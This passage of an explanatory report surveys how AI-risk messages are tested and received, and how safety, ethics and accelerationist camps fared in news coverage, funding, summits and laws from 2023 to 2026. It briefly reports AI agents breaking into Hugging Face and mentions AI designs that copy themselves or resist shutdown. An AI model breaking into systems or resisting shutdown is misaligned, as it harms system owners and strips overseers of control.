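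Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, this method forces people to choose between messages, but it measures only relative appeal. If a message about jobs would persuade 35% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 30%, the extinction message would still lose. Without a control group that saw no messages, the study can't show whether any of the 18 would change what people do. The researchers' own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

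Trippenbach and colleagues give several reasons why extinction messages fail. One is that people respond to dangers they can picture, which fits their data better than another, that people tend to avoid reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk, inequality or mental health. The children theme was powerful in focus groups because of stories of teenage suicide, which are also about death.

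Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The late July script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk had sounded like conjecture in July, but it now seemed plausible to participants.

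The August script also differed in admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction and in replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious did not report the number of participants or use a control group, so the size of the Hugging Face effect is unknown. Still, the result suggests that the weakness Trippenbach and colleagues measured in 2025 was that of abstract extinction messages, and that extinction messages may do better when tied to a real incident.

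Both rounds also started with present harms, such as lost jobs and damage to children, and then turned to catastrophe. Engagious expected the familiar worries to make the unfamiliar ones more credible, which is roughly the opposite of one distracting from the other. It didn't test the reverse order, so the results don't show whether the sequence helped.

Longer explanations may work better than slogans. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson describes a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

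At a Harvard event in March 2026 that lasted over an hour, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because attendees chose from ranges of probability and the median moved up by one range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and that 61% of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Two of the ten experts lowered their estimates.

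This survey had a self-selected audience and no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one, even anonymously. They did not ask about present harms, so the results can't show whether a persuasive talk about extinction reduces concern about them.

The ethics camp's messages have been tested less, but one small study bears on how people picture AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 250 people each read one of five short definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions, one of which added that AI has no awareness or consciousness, made people less inclined to describe AI as sentient. Everyone read a definition, so the pilot had no comparison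 group. But if the effect is real, campaigners who want people to think about biased data can apparently use a single sentence to move some of them away from picturing AI as an independent agent.

### Support for policies

A message can change what people worry about without changing what they want governments to do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how messages affect policy preferences in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read either no statement or a fictitious politician's statement about automation, AI and the economy. The optimistic version promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic version predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced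 version combined the two.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
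| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement changed people's views more than the optimistic one did. On specific policies, all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution and, less certainly, for education and for constraints on big technology companies, so even the optimistic statement did not make people less keen to regulate AI. The optimistic and balanced statements also raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points.

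The statements mainly changed the views of people who initially disagreed with them. For example, optimistic statements reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. This suggests that hearing one side's case about AI tends to move people towards the middle rather than sort them into camps.

These effects are probably larger than a real speech would produce, because participants couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed a lingering effect of two or three points. Donald Trump was also elected between the two surveys. But if the effect of a carefully read statement fades this fast,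 the effect of a single set of headlines probably does too, and any lasting effect of framing would have to come from repetition.

Accelerationist messages have done worse in other tests. Engagious also tried a techno-optimist script, but its focus groups didn't believe the promises about longevity, food and the economy, and they didn't accept AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed almost 6,200 Americans unattributed statements by well-known people. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Fewer agreed with Sam Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress (38%), David Sacks's call to cut red tape (35%) or Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral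 obligation (32%, with 31% against).

These percentages compare whole statements, which differ in more than their framing. People can more easily agree that engineers should have morals than that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever made, so the pope's statement had an advantage regardless of people's views on AI policy. The gap between Altman and Andreessen is more informative because both praised the technology. It suggests that arguing for AI on the grounds of scientific progress is easier than arguing for it as a moral duty.

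Toscano and Stone's survey also included a randomised experiment on voting. They told each respondent about one Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on states' power to regulate AI left Republicans nationally about neutral, but put off Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but people are poor at predicting their own votes, and the Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, has campaigned against limits on states' power to regulate AI.

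*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a proposed policy to see which ones win support. Across Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, respondents on average favoured safety over innovation, government authority over company authority, and international rules over national ones. The experiment measured these preferences but did not test whether a campaign could change them.

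### Competition with China

Accelerationists often argue that if the United States slows down, China will win. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) tested this argument and two replies to it. All participants learned that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article in which a national security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read that the race could increase the risk of catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

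The official's article did little to change people's views. GovAI estimated that Musk's warning cut support for more military investment in AI by 27%, but Hawking's had no clear effect even though it described the same danger, which makes the result fragile. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how people would react now.

Recent evidence comes mostly from polls that ask about China in different ways. The main ones are RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey (2026), Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group. Their results seem at first to contradict one another.

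| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important US leadership in AI is, from 0 to 10 | 72% answered 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to lead in AI | 43% said extremely or very important |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead | A majority preferred stricter rules |
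| America's New Majority Project, undated | Whether Chinese leadership in AI or rapid US development is the greater risk to American safety | A plurality said Chinese leadership |

The first two polls conflict mostly because they use different cutoffs. If RAND had counted only people who answered 9 or 10, its figure would have been about 45%, close to Pew's. The last two polls are harder to reconcile. A voter can consistently think Chinese leadership in AI is the greater danger and still want strict rules at home, but America's New Majority Project also concludes that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions. Even in its poll, only a minority favored rapid development. None of the four polls compared people who had heard the China argument with people who hadn't, so they can't show how much it changes people's minds.

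The focus groups suggest that fear of China doesn't always lead to support for acceleration. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' sessions worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men wanted a binding international agreement.

Framing AI as a race with China may matter more to officials than to voters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on what she calls an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article claims that the race framing is crowding out other AI policy. Experiments on the public can't test this claim because it is about lawmakers being distracted.

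## Records of which AI issues get news coverage, money and government attention

If extinction warnings distract institutions rather than individual readers, the effect should show up in what newspapers print, what foundations fund and what governments discuss.

### The months after the 2023 letters

2023 is the obvious year to examine, because the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared within ten weeks of each other. By autumn many critics, including Joy Buolamwini, were arguing that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Few people on either side offered evidence.

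Late that year, a member of the effective altruism community who works in AI governance tested the claim against five kinds of evidence: policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. The author said they were closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp, which gave them some reason to hope the claim was false. They also reported results that support it.

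As evidence that existential risk had not crowded out other AI issues in policy, the author cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues also cited later, and the bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference that members of Congress introduced between June and November. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the bills show only that legislators hadn't forgotten these subjects. The author counted the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November as some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

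The search data covered 14 people, organisations and topics connected with the ethics camp or with less speculative harms. Interest in 11 of them was higher after the burst of extinction coverage than between ChatGPT's release and that burst. It fell for the other three, which were Emily Bender, the Alan Turing Institute and lethal autonomous weapons. Ethics advocates also seemed to gain Twitter followers faster than before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan saw sudden jumps.

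Grants also rose, at least for a few well-known groups. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on the 2023 grant before the letters appeared.

The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest of the five. Rich countries started to worry about climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never stopped worrying about air pollution. That doesn't reveal much about AI, and the author didn't claim that it did.

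Most of these indicators rose, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were raising interest in almost everything to do with AI, and ethics topics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. The author tried to account for this by estimating how searches for existential risk affected searches for each of the 14 topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. Ten of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for "copyright" and "AI ethics".

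The author mentioned only copyright as a possible exception to the good news, and people search for copyright for many reasons besides AI. But searches for "AI ethics", the term closest to the critics' worries, also fell. That fall was statistically significant but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The two estimated increases were in searches for a person and an organisation, while the two decreases were in searches for subjects. People may have looked Bender up because of the quarrel, after the pause letter cited her paper and reporters sought her reaction. That would have given her a bigger audience without making people more curious about biased software. This explanation is a guess, and the estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the author conceded was untrue.

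### What the news was about

Before ChatGPT, leading American newspapers emphasised AI's everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the far future. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. The articles were mostly cautious in tone, but they were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it.

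*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the most useful figures for the period after ChatGPT. It covers 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. An AI model, GPT-4o, identified 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories. The last column of the table converts the published shares into shares of all 42,853 articles.

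| Harm | Share of articles that report a harm | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, including lost jobs | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environment | 1.9% | 0.7% |

These numbers are rough. The researchers sorted 1,060 effects by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented. Errors of this size could easily reverse the ranking of privacy and discrimination, but they are less likely to account for the gap between existential risk and economic harm.

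So extinction did not dominate the news, even in the period that includes both 2023 letters. But the figures combine nearly three years of coverage, and the distraction argument is about change over time. Discrimination's share of the harm stories could have fallen from 20% in 2022 to 10% in 2024 and still averaged about 13%. A month-by-month count would test the argument much better.

The categories also don't show what the stories were about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos applied a different list of risks, which GPT-4o handled more accurately, to 12,385 articles from six countries. In the United States, 36.1% of the articles from right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-wing outlets. That difference alone doesn't show that the American right had taken up the ethics camp's cause.

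The examples suggest that right-wing and left-wing outlets covered different subjects. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots favoured left-wing sources and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant because facial recognition had misidentified her. Axios noted in 2024 that Elon Musk was leading an effort to redefine AI safety as removing limits on what a model may say, which fits the right-wing stories. In stories about unsafe or failing systems, left-wing outlets wrote about ChatGPT's weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote about the end of humanity. The sample had only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets, so the percentages are less certain than the difference in subject matter.

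Neither study counted good news, which may be the bigger competitor for space. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorted 24,827 articles about generative AI, published from January 2018 to November 2023, into ten topics. The most prominent were business, companies' new technology, regulation and security, and education. The general tone was neutral to positive, with business stories more positive and stories about regulation and security more reserved. Part of the positive tone came from the companies themselves, because about 12% of the sample came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases.

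Other research has found a similar pattern, though. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". If these studies are right, an editor who wanted to run more stories about AI bias could have freed more space by cutting business stories than by cutting stories about extinction.

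News stories can also adopt one camp's assumptions without giving its topics more coverage. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found less simple boosterism than they might have expected, but also a recurring belief in "open-ended technological inevitability", the view that AI will keep advancing, whatever it leads to. Writers in both the safety and ethics camps reject this view, while the first e/acc posts depend on it.

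The tone of AI coverage varies a good deal between regions. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two AI models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles more often taught caution and less often celebrated innovation or cooperation. But North American outlets were more negative on other subjects too. About 33% of their AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of their articles on other subjects. In the other regions, the figures were 13% to 15% for AI and 15% to 25% for other subjects.

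When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the North American lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. That adjustment probably removes too much of the difference, since an article about a real danger will be negative because of the danger. Their "caution" category also covers ethics, regulation and harm of every kind, so we can't tell from it which camp's worries American readers were reading about.

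Rivalry with China is harder to measure because it isn't among Xian and colleagues' ten topics, and Allaham and colleagues sorted harms rather than national strategies. Its influence is easier to see in what officials say.

### Two guides to the same argument

News organisations also decide whom to present as a party to the debate. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP dated 15 September, divides the parties into three groups. The "doomers" include Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The accelerationists include Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia. The third group is a cautious middle made up of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

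The article includes no ethics camp and doesn't mention discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs. It mentions data centres once, as buildings that people across the United States oppose, but none of those people is in the guide. A reader would conclude that the argument is about how fast to build AI, and that four of the largest companies building it hold the moderate position. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have a better claim to that position, don't appear either.

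NPR's guide from the same month shows Timnit Gebru among the leading voices, so its readers at least encounter someone who mainly asks whom AI is hurting now. Including her keeps the companies from looking like the centre of the debate, because her criticism applies to them as much as to the accelerationists.

AFP may have left out the ethics camp because it was describing a struggle for power. The guide covers lobbying, campaign money and access to the White House at length, and Justen writes that nobody from the ethics camp holds a position of power there. But he says the same of the safety camp, and AFP included Yudkowsky, who has less access to government than most people on its list.

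Three articles are far too few to establish a decline. ITPro Today's 2023 guide gave AI ethicists a camp of their own, which could suggest one, but NPR's choice in 2026 is a counterexample.

### Research money

The usual complaint is that safety research gets far more money than ethics research. Open Philanthropy's $530 million in safety funding since 2016 averages a little over $50 million a year. Listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations between 2019 and 2023 total less than $7 million for three ethics organisations: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute.

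This comparison understates giving by the ethics side's funders, because it sets one foundation's spending on a whole field against two foundations' grants to three groups. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. In October 2025, a coalition of ten foundations called Humanity AI committed $500 million over five years to work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. That is $100 million a year, well above Open Philanthropy's average, but the money has been pledged rather than granted, and some of it will go to work that the ethics camp wouldn't call its own.

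Both totals leave out most of the field. AI companies fund much of the alignment research themselves and don't publish a comparable budget for it. Ordinary university salaries and government grants pay for much of the research on fairness. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at major conferences, which would be surprising if the ethics side were as short of money as the foundation figures suggest.

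Even an accurate total wouldn't show that AI safety had taken money from AI ethics. Open Philanthropy began with global poverty, and its staff were at first sceptical of AI safety. If they had stayed sceptical, the $530 million would more likely have gone to malaria nets or pandemic research than to studies of hiring software. The argument that safety displaced ethics is stronger where a funder had already decided to spend on AI and had to choose between the two, as a government research council might.

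### From safety to action to impact

Governments have held several international summits on AI, and their titles have changed. Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

The Bletchley summit is the best example of extinction risk taking up official time. The organisers insisted that they didn't mean to belittle misinformation, bias or automation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. This argument has some merit, since a superintelligence that escaped control in one country would threaten all of them, while a biased benefits system mainly affects the country that uses it. Britain also probably wouldn't have called world leaders together to discuss bias if it hadn't been worried about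 catastrophe. If so, the ethics camp lost little from the summit except the chance to be heard there.

At the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The final declaration addressed more of the ethics camp's concerns than the safety camp's, with passages on inclusion, working conditions and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain said this was partly because the text did not cover national security enough.

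Three days after the summit closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which it had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute's priorities would be the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

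In Britain, national security and crime displaced bias as government priorities. The new focus still covers some present harms, since criminals already use AI for fraud and to make abusive images of children. The institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept much of the safety camp's programme, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. People who worry about runaway AI can describe many of their concerns in terms of weapons and hacking, which security officials understand, but it is much harder to describe a biased hiring system that way. This gives the ethics camp a stronger complaint than the usual one that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The stronger complaint is about what governments consider a threat, and it would exist even if nobody talked about extinction.

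The US government moved in the same direction. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights drew on the ethics camp's work, according to Justen, while the headings of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included accelerating innovation and building infrastructure. The change was less sudden than it looks from these documents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios column about private conversations with Biden's senior officials. The officials talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the columnists got the impression that every decision was meant to keep China from winning. If they were right, counting the topics in Biden's executive order overestimates how much present harms mattered to the people who wrote it.

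Politicians in both parties describe AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, telling a Senate hearing in May 2025 that America has to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying much the same. The paper blames this "arms race framing" for deregulation at home. The framing can't be the whole explanation, because Biden's officials believed in the race and still issued rules on bias and fraud. Justen points out that people use China to argue for opposite policies. For example, safety advocates want to deny China advanced chips, while the Tech Right wants to sell chips widely so that other countries come to depend on American technology.

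Judging by these records, some attention shifted from present harms to extinction risk in 2023, mostly in Britain, and more shifted from present harms to growth and national security from 2025 on. Extinction risk also received less attention at the summits. But each host chose an agenda that suited it, so the summit titles are a poor guide to what the world's governments cared about. India organised its summit around "People, Planet and Progress", and only one of its seven working groups was about safe and trustworthy AI. Others dealt with skills, inclusion, science, economic growth and access to computing power. Several of these topics concern fairness in who gets to use AI, whereas the ethics camp in the United States has mostly asked whom it is used on.

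## Alliances and conflicts over particular AI laws and agreements, 2023 to 2026

### Two laws about powerful models

While summit agendas drifted from safety towards growth, the European Union wrote both camps' concerns into one binding law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work, and sets duties for "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. If training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

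Both the safety and ethics camps asked for rules on general-purpose models, which the European Commission had left out of its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for them because it expected such systems to become more dangerous as they improved. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and dozens of other researchers asked for similar rules. They thought harm often begins in the training data, and that developers would otherwise use a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to their customers. Late that year France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect. The final text kept the binding rules but excused open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The European Parliament adopted it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Human rights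 groups complained that the Act still gave police, border and security agencies too many exemptions.

Companies and governments can accept one camp's part of the Act and resist the other's. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter of the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. A year later the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, so the rules on biased hiring software will take effect more than two years after the rules on dangerous models. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that businesses needed lighter rules, so it would be a mistake to blame the delay on talk of extinction.

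California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, dealt almost entirely with catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon that AI helped to build, or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year.

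The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Marc Andreessen's firm opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Sam Altman had asked senators for federal licences fifteen months earlier, but the government never introduced them.

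Some critics of the bill shared the ethics camp's worries. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who advocates "human-centered" AI, wrote that it would hurt academic and open-source researchers and did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Andreessen's firm had invested in her start-up, so she may have had a reason to dislike the bill, but she was right that it didn't address bias or deepfakes. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. She was applying the distraction argument to a single bill, but California's legislature also passed deepfake bills that year, which counts against the argument here too.

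Open-source developers had a more technical objection. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, and can't switch off other people's copies. A duty to be able to shut down a model could therefore have made publishing it illegal. Wiener amended the bill to limit this duty to copies the developer controlled, and to make anyone who spent at least $10 million adapting a model responsible for the result. This met the literal objection, but developers still feared, and nobody could rule out, that Meta and others would stop publishing their best models to avoid lawsuits.

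Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and that the bill did not factor in whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. An ethics writer could agree with both points and still regret the veto, because it left the companies with no new duties. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill from the same senator. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which does not require outside audits.

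### Keeping the states' power to regulate

In 2025 the accelerationists tried to block state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and senators rewrote the ban so that states that kept regulating AI would lose federal money. David Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz and most of the large AI companies supported the ban. They argued that firms can't comply with fifty sets of rules and still stay ahead of China.

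The opposition, which Justen calls a "horseshoe coalition", included Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Safety groups, ethics groups and many state officials of both parties also joined. Their reasons varied a good deal.

| Opponent | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Marjorie Taylor Greene, Republican representative | Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years, and states have a right to respond |
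| Marsha Blackburn, Republican senator | States have to protect children and musicians until Congress does |
| 40 state attorneys general of both parties | States already have laws against deepfakes and against software that helps landlords raise rents |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Ten years is too long when AI is changing this fast and no federal rule makes companies disclose their risks |

Greene had voted for the House bill and said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it. People who wanted a Colorado law against discriminatory software, people who wanted a New York law against catastrophic risk, and conservatives who cared mostly about federalism all had reason to oppose the ban, and they didn't need to agree on what states should do with their power. This makes blocking legislation easier than writing it, and the coalition has yet to write a federal AI law together.

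On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Blackburn had just abandoned a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some child safety laws. Once defeat was certain, Cruz and other supporters of the ban also voted to remove it, so the number of senators who objected to the ban itself must have been well below 99.

The Tech Right tried again that November by asking Congress to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it. When that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order in December. Justen writes that the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, and directed two federal agencies to develop standards that would override state laws. Sacks stood beside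 Trump at the signing. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable" and accused "tech bros" of turning the president's base against him.

Bannon had a point about enforcement, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court to block the law, and only Congress can preempt state AI laws in general. But a threat to withhold federal money may discourage a state from legislating even if nobody carries it out.

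The order singled out Colorado's discrimination law for criticism, making an ethics measure its first target. It also proposed that a future federal law leave states free to protect children. That exemption looks designed to satisfy conservatives like Blackburn, and it may eventually divide the coalition. The White House then proposed a national framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes as overriding state laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted it by the start of July.

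A different bargain could divide the safety camp from the ethics camp. If Congress offered strict federal rules on the most powerful models in return for preempting state laws, a safety group might reasonably accept, since a catastrophe wouldn't be confined to one state. An ethics group would lose Colorado's law and get little in exchange.

### Signing for different reasons

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement of about thirty words calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction,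 which contained no demands on their companies, but none of them signed this one when it appeared.

A preamble listed reasons ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction, so a signatory could choose among them. Of the statement's two conditions, scientific consensus concerns whether people can keep control and public buy-in concerns who should decide, so someone who trusted the engineers completely could still sign because of the second. The statement gave no way to measure either condition, and its supporters might disagree sharply over whether a particular system had met them.

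The organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March were at least as varied. They include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI. Another, the campaign group Ekō, asks the public to sign a declaration that contains the same conditional ban. That declaration, as set out in *Say No To Reckless AI*, also demands an off-switch for powerful systems and forbids designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Its opening paragraphs mention jobs, childhood, faith, privacy and unaccountable institutions. They don't discuss hiring software or facial recognition, but the declaration does require companies to represent their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly, which people who fear AI and people who think it is oversold can both support.

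A church or a union risks very little by endorsing a declaration, but AI companies have more to lose when they sign an agreement. In 2026, the White House asked them to sign one.

The process began with an executive order on 2 June that let the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release (Newsday, 2026). Developers could choose whether to take part. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the review framework, which he had kept confidential. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts before complaining about the secrecy.

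On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) interpreted the accord as making self-regulation the US government's official response to a series of safety failures (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

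Amodei and Sacks both accepted the accord because each could see it leading to a different outcome. Amodei saw it as a step towards binding rules, and it does mention future "laws or regulations", while for an accelerationist it is a reason not to write any. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this doesn't make it enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, similarly objected that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes.

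The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then. One purpose of the controls is to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. This is a sensible request after the Hugging Face break-in.

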